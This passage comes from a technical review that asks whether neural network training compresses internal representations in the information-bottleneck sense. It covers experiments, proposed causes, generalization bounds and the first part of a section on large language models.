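If compression means information loss, the premise can only be tested on networks that can lose information during training, such as those with coarse activations or internal noise, and with a sample large enough to keep the estimate from saturating. For the premise to hold, I(X;T) must then fall until the layer is close to the information curve. A fall alone is not enough because, as Nothnagel and Geiger point out, a representation can also become compressed by losing information about the task. For a deterministic network that gives every input its own activations, the premise is either false or trivial. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, a layer of such a network keeps all 12 bits, which is not optimal at any finite β. The layer is optimal at infinite β, but only because any representation that keeps all the information about the task is optimal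 there, including an exact copy of the input.

If compression means clustering, ordinary networks can satisfy the premise, but its defenders have to justify the scale at which they measure. They could do so by the amount of noise a network tolerates without making more errors. The result should also hold when the network is rescaled in a way that leaves its function unchanged, and the clusters should group inputs with similar probabilities for the target. The binned or noisy representation should also lie close to the information bottleneck curve. Conklin and colleagues' soft-entropy estimates for language models have to meet the same requirements.

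## Experiments on whether training compresses

### The 2017 experiment

Much of the debate about compression goes back to one experiment in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a task with 4,096 inputs. Each input is 12 binary digits, which stand for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. A rule computes a number that stays the same when the sphere rotates, and compares it with a threshold to give one of two labels. The labels are about equally common, and a little noise in the rule leaves I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits.

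The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, from input to output, with tanh activations in the hidden layers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 of them with stochastic gradient descent, each starting from different random weights and using a different random 85 per cent of the inputs. They added no explicit penalty on complexity. After sorting each neuron's activations into 30 bins, they calculated both mutual informations over all 4,096 inputs, so I(T;Y) also reflects how well the network handles inputs it was not trained on.

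Before training, the deeper layers held much less information about the label than the early ones. Training then went through two phases. In the fitting phase, which took a few hundred epochs (passes through the training examples), I(T;Y) rose quickly. In the compression phase, which took up most of the remaining 9,000 or so epochs, I(X;T) slowly fell.

The effect of the compression phase depended on the amount of training data. In networks with slightly different layer widths, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared training on 5, 45 and 85 per cent of the inputs. The fitting phase looked similar with little data and with a lot. But with 5 per cent, or about 205 inputs, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label, whereas with 85 per cent that information mostly kept rising. Compression also varied between layers. When they compared networks with one to six hidden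 layers, a first hidden layer of 12 neurons kept all the information about both the input and the label, although they write that every hidden layer eventually compresses.

### How close the layers came to the optimum

The second premise requires I(X;T) to fall and the layers to reach the information curve. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the self-consistent equations to test whether the layers reach the curve. For each layer of the trained networks, they put the binned decoder p(y|t) into the encoder equation to get the optimal encoder for any chosen β. They then found the β that minimized the average KL divergence of the layer's own encoder from the optimal one. The five layers they plotted lay very close to the information curve, at points where its slope matched 1/β. The best-fitting β was smaller in deeper layers, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had expected.

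Closeness to the curve is weak evidence in this task, however, because the labels contain so little noise. The input leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, so guessing the likelier label for each input is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time. That guess contains at most 1 bit of information about the input, but at least 0.95 of the 0.99 bits that the input provides about the label. The curve therefore rises by less than 0.04 bits as information about the input increases from 1 bit to the full 12. Any layer that keeps nearly all the label information lies almost on the curve, even if it is an exact copy of the input.

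The match between the slopes is a harder test, but it can only be approximate. A binned layer always gives the same input the same representation. At a finite β, the encoder equation assigns each input to every representation in use with nonzero probability, unless the KL divergence between the input's label distribution and the representation's is infinite. Here the divergence is always finite because both labels are possible for every input. A layer that distinguishes any inputs therefore can't satisfy the equations exactly, but it can come close, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby report agreement within their numerical precision.

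### Fifty networks at nearby points

The experiment also gave the first evidence for the third premise, that different networks reach the same point. The layers of the 50 networks followed very similar paths through the information plane and ended at nearby points. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used this similarity to justify plotting the average path instead of 50 separate ones.

But these networks shared the same layer widths, activation function and task, and differed only in their starting weights and training samples. The bins restrict the end points further. Once tanh neurons saturate, nearly all their activations fall into the two outermost bins, so a layer of three neurons can hold little more than 3 bits. A network that has learned the task must also keep close to 0.99 bits of information about the label. Together, these limits mean that a deep layer can end up in only a small part of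 the plane, whatever it has learned.

The experiment also does not show that the 50 networks had the same representation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that "there are clearly many different layers that correspond to the same IB representation". If they mean that these layers are recodings of one another, this is compatible with the fourth premise. But we cannot tell from the two coordinates whether they are, because layers with the same coordinates can group the inputs differently.

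### Tanh, ReLU and linear networks

Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and divided the full range of activations over the training run into 100 bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

They also trained larger networks on MNIST digits, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, and replaced the bins with the kernel estimate. Again the tanh network compressed and the ReLU network did not, except in its output layer, whose sigmoid neurons saturate at both ends as tanh neurons do. On the original task, an estimator based on distances between nearest neighbours gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, which their single-neuron model predicts.

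Saxe and colleagues calculated the information exactly in linear networks, whose neurons output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged, after adding Gaussian noise for the analysis. Their network had 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, and learned from 100 examples to imitate another linear network whose outputs contained noise. I(X;T) did not fall during training. All the inputs had the same variance, and the network being imitated had independent random weights, so no direction in the input varied more than the others or was more likely to be relevant. In real data, the features that vary most might also be the most relevant, but Saxe and colleagues did not investigate this case.

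### Losing only irrelevant information

A network can lose irrelevant information, as the bottleneck predicts, without a fall in the total I(X;T). Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 that had no effect on the target. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, but information about the relevant inputs grew so much that the total showed no compression phase. The network lost irrelevant information while it was fitting the data, whereas the 2017 account puts compression in a later phase.

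Even a single neuron can gain information about its inputs as a whole while losing information about an irrelevant one. Suppose it receives one relevant and one irrelevant input, both independent standard Gaussian variables, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to their weighted sum. When both weights are 1, the neuron's output carries 0.79 bits about the two inputs together and 0.29 bits about the irrelevant one. If the relevant weight grows to 3 and the other stays at 1, the total rises to 1.73 bits, but the information about the irrelevant input falls to 0.07 bits, because the stronger relevant signal makes the irrelevant input harder to detect.

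A layer with many neurons could represent relevant and irrelevant inputs separately, so the relevant signal need not mask the irrelevant one. The experiment still supports a weaker form of the second premise, in which training removes information that the task does not need while the total information stays the same or rises. An optimal representation would contain no information about the 70 irrelevant inputs, so a partial fall in that information brings the layer closer to the optimum but may still leave it far away.

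### Compression in noisy networks

Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks with the original task and layer widths, but with noise in every hidden neuron, so that information loss was possible. They obtained different results from different versions:

| Version | Standard deviation of the noise | Test accuracy | I(X;T) during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Rises, then falls in the deeper layers |
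| Tanh with nearly orthonormal weights | 0.005 | 98% | No lasting fall after small early fluctuations |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |

In the ordinary tanh version, the information in the three-neuron fifth layer grew until epoch 28 as the activations for different inputs moved apart. Around epoch 80, the activations began to gather into clusters, and the information dropped. Later, saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further. Most of the inputs in a cluster had the same label.

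To check that clustering was the cause, Goldfeld and colleagues trained the second version with an extra step after each update of the weights W:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W

Here I is the identity matrix and α is 0.00005. The step pulls the weight vectors of a layer's neurons towards unit length and right angles to each other. With this step, most neurons did not saturate, tight clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared. A network of the same size can therefore learn this task at least as well without compressing.

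The linear version also compressed, so compression doesn't require saturation. Its layers become steadily narrower, so it projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, where they formed several clusters. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues had as many hidden neurons as inputs, which may be why it did not compress. In a ReLU version, Goldfeld and colleagues found almost no compression. Some activations gathered at zero, but others spread out along the positive axis, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Doubling the noise in the tanh network to 0.01 also weakened compression. The neurons still saturated and the activations still clustered, but I(X;T) fell only slightly, for the same reason as in their single-neuron example.

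In their deterministic digit classifier, the clustering by digit had appeared after one epoch, but only in the two fully connected layers. The two earlier convolutional layers, which applied the same small filters across the whole image, did little to separate the digits. In the third layer, the binned information of most individual neurons declined over 128 epochs, even though the layer as a whole still distinguished nearly every image. Each neuron can lose information while the layer loses almost none, because different neurons may blur different distinctions.

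### Twenty sets of experiments

By 2020, many other groups had looked for compression. The main table of Geiger's review has 20 entries, one of which covers two papers. Compression appeared in 6 entries and not in 5, and the results were mixed in the other 9.

This count is weak evidence of how common compression is, because the entries differ in their networks, data and estimators. Results differed even among three groups that all trained neural networks to estimate a lower bound on the information. Jónsson and colleagues saw compression in the deep layers from the first epoch. Darlow and Storkey saw it at the end of training, and more strongly in the early layers. Elad and colleagues saw none unless they used weight decay.

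Other results only seem to disagree. Saxe and colleagues used a kernel estimate that assumed a fixed amount of noise and found no compression in a ReLU network trained on the original task. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* adjusted the noise in every epoch to the layer's largest activation and reported compression late in training on the same task. As with bins, growing activations raise the estimate if the noise is fixed but not if it is adjusted to them, so both results can be correct for the same network.

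The adaptive study also weakens the evidence for the third premise. Geiger reports that it found I(X;T) could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay constant, depending on a network's random starting weights. The similar paths of the 50 networks from 2017 therefore do not occur with every activation function and estimator.

Geiger names three studies in which the networks themselves kept the mutual information finite, so that a fall could mean a real loss of information. They do not agree either:

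- Raj and colleagues used networks whose weights and activations could only be +1 or −1. All the layers compressed, but they did so while fitting the labels, without a separate phase.
- Nguyen and Choi used neurons that switch on at random, with probabilities set by the previous layer, and calculated the information exactly on the original task. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) rose throughout training. Even a penalty on I(X;T) did not produce a phase in which it fell.
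- Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in some of their noisy networks and none in others.

### Networks that keep all the information

In wide layers and convolutional layers, estimates of I(X;T) often stay at their maximum throughout training. Geiger concludes that convolutional layers behave like invertible functions, at least on the images in the dataset. These networks still classify well without a measurable fall in I(X;T).

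Researchers have also built networks that are invertible by design. One common method splits a layer's input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a together with b + f(a), where f can be any function the network learns. Subtracting f(a) from the second half of the output recovers b, so the layer loses no information. A later layer can swap the halves so that both change. Geiger cites results on invertible networks as further evidence that a network can be invertible and still classify well.

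The invertible layers of such a classifier keep every detail of the input, far more than a minimal sufficient statistic would, although its last step must discard information to name a class. A network can therefore classify well without its hidden layers reaching the information bottleneck optimum at any finite β. Good performance alone doesn't imply that a network is near the optimum, though ordinary training might still bring ordinary networks there.

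### Exact measurements with 8-bit activations

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, tried to settle the dispute by removing the estimation step. During training, they rounded each activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's lowest and highest activations. The next layer received only the rounded values, so the network could not use the details that rounding removed, as it can when activations are binned only afterwards. The range grew and shrank with the activations, so a change of scale alone would not look like compression.

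They trained tanh and ReLU networks on the original task for 8,000 epochs and repeated each experiment 50 times. The output layer first fitted and then compressed in both kinds of network. This layer's two outputs always add up to 1, so they can take at most 256 values and hold at most 8 of the 12 bits about the input. In the tanh network, the last hidden layer fitted, with a smaller compression partway through, and then compressed, while the information in the earlier layers hardly changed. In the ReLU network, no hidden layer had a compression phase, and I(X;T) in the last hidden layer rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

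This task has only 4,096 possible inputs, so Lorenzen and colleagues could use all of them to calculate the information without sampling. Nothnagel and Geiger's objection that 8-bit layers have too many possible patterns for reliable estimates from a sample therefore does not apply here. It does affect Lorenzen and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, where the values are exact only for the images in the dataset.

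For the digits, Lorenzen and colleagues used a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons and trained it 20 times. Small compression phases appeared in the hidden layers around epoch 1,500, but the narrow layers limited the network's accuracy to about 90 per cent. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95 per cent, and all their layers except the last kept the maximum amount of information. On the original task, rounding to 4 bits made the network lose more information but also fit the labels less well. Networks generally performed worse when they forced hidden layers to lose more information.

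### Dropout and wide layers

Few practical networks use additive noise, but many use dropout during training, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that ordinary dropout leaves I(X;T) infinite when the input is continuous, unless it blocks all information. For example, if ten neurons each stay on 80 per cent of the time, all ten stay on in about 11 per cent of cases. In those cases the exact activations contain infinitely many bits about the input, so the average over all cases is infinite too.

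Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number with a mean of 1. Adilova and colleagues showed that the mutual information I(X;T) is then finite under mild conditions, and estimated it as the entropy of the noisy activations minus their entropy given the input. If all the activations of a layer shrink by a factor of 20, so does the noise, and I(X;T) stays the same. Under fixed noise, such rescaling changes I(X;T), which made different networks hard to compare.

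In LeNet, a small convolutional network for images, the new estimate clearly fell during training, while a binned estimate for the same layer did not. Adilova and colleagues write that their results strongly indicate a compression phase but do not conclusively confirm or refute the information bottleneck hypothesis. They found compression with both Gaussian dropout and another variant, information dropout. Only the Gaussian result is evidence about ordinary training, because information dropout adds a penalty on I(X;T) to the training objective.

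The main obstacle to estimating mutual information in wide layers is the number of samples needed. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) adds a little noise to the network and then compresses the data with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code. It estimates the mutual information from the codes, which have far fewer dimensions than the data. Compression leaves the mutual information unchanged if the code determines the original exactly.

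The error can be large if the compression discards information about the target. Suppose the data have two components, one with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to the target and one with a variance of 1 that determines it. The one-dimensional linear code that best reconstructs the data keeps only the first component, so it loses all information about the target. Butakov and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind can be arbitrarily large. They therefore tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information before applying it to a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. In that network they observed signs of several fitting and compression phases, whereas the original account has only one of each. The phases seemed to follow changes in how fast the training loss was falling.

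### Compression under a different definition

The finding that ReLU networks often don't compress has led some researchers to change the quantity being measured. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced I(X;T) with a complexity term based on individual input features:

(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

N is the number of features, Xᵢ is one of them, and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable that gives extra weight to combinations of prediction and label that occur more often than they would by chance. The term is small when the correct output depends on all the features jointly and neither Xᵢ nor X₋ᵢ alone is very informative.

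With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found compression phases in networks with each of five activation functions, including tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. They also trained residual networks of 20 to 110 layers, which add each block's input to its output, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The new measure fell during training, while the standard one showed little or no compression. They estimated all these values by binning, and for the photographs they first reduced the 3,072 pixel values to 50 components.

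These results do not support the second premise, because the new term can fall without any loss of information. Suppose the input is two random bits and the network predicts the label perfectly, so that Q is the same as the label. If the label is a copy of the first bit, the term equals 0.5 bits. If the label indicates whether the two bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about it, and the term is zero. In both cases, the output contains exactly 1 bit of information about the input. The term also relates the input to the network's predictions, so it does not describe what any hidden layer contains.

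### How much of its input a trained layer passes on

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied much larger networks by asking a more limited question. A convolutional layer reads one small patch of its input at a time. They took patches from 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output, and tested it on 8,000 other images. Their score is

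R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score measures what a linear decoder can recover, which can be much less than the information present. It also gives more weight to features that vary a lot.

Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² usually fell with depth. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet photographs, it started close to 1 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. But much of this loss comes from the architecture. R² was lower in layers with few outputs relative to the number of directions in which their input patches varied. Four layers of one network had the same shape but had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The inputs to the layer with the value of 0.85 varied in about half as many directions as the inputs to the other three.

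To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave the same patches to layers with random weights. They did this for 13 models, including four trained on CIFAR photographs. In 10 of them, the trained layers scored lower on average than the random ones, as the bottleneck predicts. But the differences were small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039, and three of the ten decreases were smaller than 0.01, which they regard as within the decoder's margin of error. Since they compared finished networks with random ones, the results do not show whether the decrease came in a separate phase of training.

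Training seems to have opposing effects on recoverability. When Spiridonov and colleagues gave a random layer the directions that trained weights respond to, R² rose in 11 of the 13 models. R² fell in all 13 when they copied only how strongly the weights respond along each direction, and also when they matched how often each neuron was active. These effects can nearly cancel, so a small net change does not mean that training left the layer unchanged.

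A high score in a deep layer can also be misleading, because it measures how much of the variance in that layer's own input is preserved, and earlier layers may already have discarded most of the original image. In the last convolutional layer of one architecture, R² was 0.98 after training on ten classes of photographs and 0.75 after training on a hundred. Random layers showed almost the same average gap between the two datasets, so the difference probably comes from what earlier layers passed on.

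## What could make a network compress

The second premise needs a cause as well as evidence. Classifiers and language models usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the average surprise at the correct answer. If q(y|t) is the probability that the later layers assign to y after receiving t, the loss is

H(Y) − I(T;Y) + the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t))

The data fix H(Y), so training can lower the loss only by increasing the information T carries about the target or by making better use of that information. The loss does not include I(X;T), the information T carries about the input, so any compression must have another cause.

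### Noise in gradient descent

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm sets the direction of each step using a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. For about the first 350 epochs, which they called the drift phase, the average gradient in their network was much larger than this variation, and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. In the diffusion phase that followed, the average gradient was small compared with its fluctuations, and the weights wandered almost at random. I(X;T) started to fall at the same epoch that the diffusion phase began.

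Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a maximum-entropy argument to explain how diffusion leads to compression. Diffusion spreads the weights over all the values that keep the training error low, until their distribution has the highest entropy that this error allows. They claimed that this also maximizes H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once T is known, and so makes I(X;T) as small as the error allows.

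The argument also predicts that extra layers save time. The entropy of a freely diffusing quantity grows with the logarithm of time, so the number of epochs needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If K layers each start from the compressed output of the layer before, they can divide the total into smaller amounts ΔI₁, ΔI₂ and so on, and

exp(ΔI₁ + ΔI₂ + … + ΔI_K) ≫ exp(ΔI₁) + exp(ΔI₂) + … + exp(ΔI_K)

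For example, compressing by 6 units in one layer would take about e⁶ ≈ 403 steps, but three layers that compress by 2 units each would need only 3e² ≈ 22. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer still had too little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers had all of it at the output within 400 epochs. But 400 epochs is hardly longer than the drift phase, so the extra layers may have sped up fitting rather than diffusion.

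Saxe and colleagues objected that the maximum-entropy argument confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Diffusion makes the final weights vary between training runs, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input to a single network whose weights are known. Suppose a neuron outputs wX, and training can leave w anywhere between 1 and 10. Dividing the output by w still recovers X exactly in every run.

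They also tested the claim directly by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples and so has no random fluctuations. The tanh networks compressed as robustly as with stochastic gradient descent, and the ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The compression that binning reveals in tanh networks therefore does not require noise.

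The two gradient phases are not sufficient for compression either. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the transition from drift to diffusion in a network trained on MNIST digits, and took it as a sign that the network would also compress. Saxe and colleagues found the same transition in every network they examined, including linear networks and networks trained on MNIST that did not compress. We should expect this transition whenever the training error levels off, because the average gradient then becomes small.

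### Saturation and low-rank solutions

In tanh networks, saturation is a better explanation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that the weights in their networks grew considerably during training, and large weights saturate tanh neurons. Saxe and colleagues point out that saturation could also explain why training slows when compression begins, because saturated neurons pass smaller gradients back to earlier layers. But saturation depends on the activation function, so it doesn't explain why networks in general would approach the bottleneck optimum.

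Weight decay keeps the weights small, which should make saturation rarer. Yet Elad and colleagues saw compression only when they used weight decay, so small weights may favour compression in some other way, perhaps by making the network respond to fewer directions in the input.

Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, measure compression by a layer's local rank. They take the matrix of derivatives of the layer's weighted sums with respect to the network's input, and average its rank over the data. This gives the average number of independent directions in which a small change to the input affects the layer. If a layer's two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and 2(x₁ + x₂), the local rank is 1, because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount changes neither. In practice the derivatives almost never cancel exactly, so they count only the directions in which the weighted sums change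 by more than a small threshold ε per unit change in the input.

Their theory does not require explicit weight decay. Earlier work had shown that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent on a classification loss tends towards solutions of a particular problem, which is to find the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Patel and Shwartz Ziv prove that at the best solution to this problem, a very deep network has at least one layer whose local rank is at most about

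2‖W‖²/ε²

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which that layer's weights stretch any input. The limit does not depend directly on the number of neurons. But the earlier results guarantee only a stationary point of the problem, which may not be the best solution, and the theorem covers only one layer.

The drop was more general in Patel and Shwartz Ziv's experiments. They trained a three-layer network on Gaussian data with 100 inputs and a four-layer network on MNIST, each with 200 neurons per hidden layer. In both networks, the local rank of every layer fell markedly near the end of training. They identify this fall with the compression phase reported in 2017.

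A low local rank does not necessarily mean that a layer has lost information. If a layer outputs x₁ and 0.001x₂, its local rank is 1 at a threshold of 0.01, but the output still determines both inputs. The link between local rank and the bottleneck has been proven only for Gaussian data, where the optimal representation gains dimensions as β passes its critical values. Networks trained on an approximate bottleneck objective followed this pattern on Gaussian data. On images of digits and clothing, local rank also rose with β, but accuracy fell. This result is hard to interpret because raising β puts more weight on prediction, which would normally raise accuracy.

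### Limited information in the weights

A network might also compress because its weights can hold only limited information. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, treat the trained weights W as a random variable that depends on the training set S. They show that a network can lower its cross-entropy loss by memorizing labels in its weights, and propose adding a penalty, λ I(W;S), to the loss to prevent this.

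With random labels, memorizing one more label reduces the loss by as much as it increases I(W;S), so memorizing helps only if λ is below 1. Achille and Soatto trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, and all of them switched abruptly from memorizing to not memorizing at a λ slightly below 1. With the real labels, a network could fit the data without much overfitting over a wide range of λ above 1, because it could learn rules that apply to many images.

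To connect the weights with the activations, Achille and Soatto multiply each weight by a random number with a mean of 1. The amount of noise is set by α, and a larger α means that the weights hold less information about the training set. If layer k has dₖ neurons and noise αₖ, their bound for a later representation T is

I(X;T) ≤ the smallest value of dₖ [g(αₖ) + 1], where g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

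The unit here is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. For a layer of ten neurons, the limit is 48 bits when α is 0.01 and 18 bits when α is 1. Limiting the information in one layer's weights also limits how much information all later layers can hold about the input. The proof assumes that the activations are roughly Gaussian and that a layer's inputs are uncorrelated.

If T keeps everything the input says about the label, a lower I(X;T) has to come from irrelevant details. For any feature N that is independent of the label, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat or dog, Achille and Soatto prove that

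I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

If a representation holds 5 bits about the photograph, and 1 of them identifies the species, at most 4 can be about the lighting. In a test on digits partly covered by random clutter, networks with less information in their weights had less information about the clutter in their representations, but kept the information about the digit.

These networks had an explicit penalty on the weights. Achille and Soatto argue that ordinary training has a similar effect, because stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The weights then need less precision, so they need to hold less information. But the bound applies to a network that computes with noisy weights. An ordinary trained network uses its exact weights, so α is zero and the bound is infinite. Even with a great deal of noise, the bound for ten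 neurons never falls below 14.4 bits, so it could not rule out that the neurons keep all 12 bits of the input in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task.

### Adding compression to the loss

Researchers can also make a network compress by penalizing I(X;T) during training. Neither mutual information term in the bottleneck objective is easy to compute, so in 2017 Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds, in a method called the deep variational information bottleneck.

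The bound for the target comes from the cross-entropy formula at the start of this section. A KL divergence is never negative, so

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − the average of log₂(1/q(y|t))

For the input, I(X;T) is the average KL divergence of p(t|x) from p(t), the overall distribution of representations. That distribution is hard to compute, but replacing it with any fixed distribution r(t) can only increase the average. Putting both bounds into I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) and dropping the constant gives a loss that a network can minimize:

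the average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) + β log₂(1/q(y|t))

For each input, the encoder computes the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution and draws t from it. The first term rewards the encoder for adding noise and keeping the means close together, and the second rewards it for keeping inputs with different labels apart.

The first bound can be loose. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, the encoder gives them means of 2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and r(t) is a standard Gaussian. The penalty is then 3.3 bits, although T can hold at most 1 bit about the input. The bottleneck networks that Adilova and colleagues studied reduce this problem by learning a separate r(t|y) for each class, and penalize only the information about the input beyond the label, I(X;T|Y). *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to a layer that predicts human-readable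 concepts.

At larger scale, Zou and Zhou (2025), in *IBNorm*, build compression into the network instead of the loss. Many networks contain normalization layers, which subtract the mean of a group of activations, divide by their standard deviation, and then rescale and shift the result. IBNorm first pulls each activation x towards the group's mean μ, replacing its distance r = |x − μ| with r/λ, ln(1 + r/λ) or tanh(r/λ), where λ sets the strength of the compression. They trained image classifiers with this layer, and also language models of up to a billion parameters. One classifier, a vision transformer, classified 71.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with standard layer normalization and 76.8 per cent with the logarithmic version of IBNorm.

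This gain probably does not come from compression. The linear version, r/λ, divides every distance from the mean by λ, and the next step divides by a standard deviation that is also λ times smaller. The two changes cancel, so the output matches standard layer normalization, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Yet Zou and Zhou report 75.8 per cent for this version, so it achieves most of the improvement. Their theorem that IBNorm always achieves a strictly better bottleneck score also cannot hold for the linear version. The other two versions do change the activations, but all three functions are strictly increasing, so they compress activations geometrically, by pulling them towards the mean, without losing information.

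### Whether compression helps generalization

If compressed representations predicted better on new data, that might be a reason to expect them in successful networks. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ))/2n)

where the gap is the difference between the loss on new data and on the n training examples. The conjecture fails if the encoder learns from those same examples, as Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed with a counterexample. An encoder of this kind might memorize 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, output the right label for each, and output "cat" for every other photograph. T has two values and so holds at most 1 bit. With 95 per cent confidence, the conjecture would limit the gap in error rate to 1.7 percentage points. But the network makes no errors in training and is wrong about half the time on new photographs.

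Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding the information that the encoder E holds about the training set S. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

gap ≲ √((I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S) + 1)/n)

The memorizing encoder has a small I(X;T|Y) but a very large I(E;S), because a different training set would have given it a different list of photographs. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about it. If an encoder is fixed in advance, for example by training it on other data, I(E;S) is zero and compressing the representation is enough. The bound holds for every layer, so one can choose the layer where it is lowest. Early layers usually have a large I(X;T|Y) and a small I(E;S), and later layers the reverse.

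The theorem assumes a bounded loss, independent training examples, and finite numbers of possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer. Kawaguchi and colleagues extend it to networks with infinite I(X;T) by allowing binned activations. If binning changes the loss on any input by at most C, the bound increases by 2C. Wider bins lower the measured information but raise C, so widening them does not necessarily improve the guarantee. This tradeoff is one way to justify a scale of measurement, and the estimates behind the 2017 experiment lacked such a justification.

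Their experiments support including both terms, though the size of the benefit varies. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated the information by adding noise to the activations for the analysis. I(X;T|Y) at its lowest layer correlated at 0.71 with the gap in loss, and adding the information in the weights raised the correlation to 0.85. By rank correlation, however, the plain average of I(X;T) over the layers did almost as well as the best combined measure (0.85 compared with 0.86).

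Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, are not convinced by this bound. They compare it to an earlier one by Vera and colleagues, in which a term that grows with the number of possible representations is usually so large that the bound guarantees nothing. They also object that I(X;T) ignores how simple the encoder is, since any invertible recoding leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Their own bound uses the number of bits needed to describe the representations of the training and test examples together. It applies to deterministic networks and can account for a benefit from clustering.

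The information in the weights may matter more than the information in the activations. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that I(E;S) is at most the average length of a code that describes the network's weights. To estimate that length, Yang, Shi and colleagues train a network on part of the data, use its predictions to encode the next batch of labels, retrain it with those labels included, and repeat. They then subtract the bits the final network would need to encode all the labels. The remainder correlated above 0.9 with the generalization error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it can be computed without test data or an estimate of mutual information.

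Generalization and compression of the activations can also occur separately. Saxe and colleagues' ReLU networks generalized well without compressing, and their linear networks did not compress whether they generalized well or overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the inputs in the 2017 task kept compressing while it overfitted, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks had when training data were scarce. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes from such results that the bottleneck does not causally explain generalization.

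None of these cases contradicts Kawaguchi and colleagues, who describe compression as one way to control the generalization gap, but not a necessary one. A network with a high I(X;T) can have a smaller gap than its bound allows, and one with a low I(X;T) can still overfit through its encoder. Adilova and colleagues conjecture that the influence may have run the other way, from how well their networks generalized to both the mutual information and the clustering.

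Even if compression improved predictions on new data, this benefit could not directly make gradient descent compress, because the algorithm uses only the training loss. The benefit could have an indirect effect, because researchers choose architectures and training settings by testing networks on held-out data. Compression might then be common in the networks that people keep, but its amount could vary between designs, and this selection does not require it to stop at the information curve.

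## Compression in large language models

Most experiments on compression used small networks, but the evidence that different networks reach the same optimum now comes mainly from large language models. Conklin and colleagues, who make the most direct claim of this kind, measured I(X;T) and I(T;Y) in dozens of models, some at many stages of pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They conclude that pre-training approaches an optimal compression of the data, and that finished models from different developers end near the same point. If so, the second and third premises would hold for the networks whose shared representations researchers most want to explain.

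### The soft-entropy estimator

Sorting every neuron's activations into bins takes too much memory in a large model. One of the models, OLMo2 32B, has 64 layers and represents each token by 5,120 activations in every layer. Conklin and colleagues instead used the soft-entropy estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It treats a token's activations in one layer as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. The calculation for a layer goes as follows:

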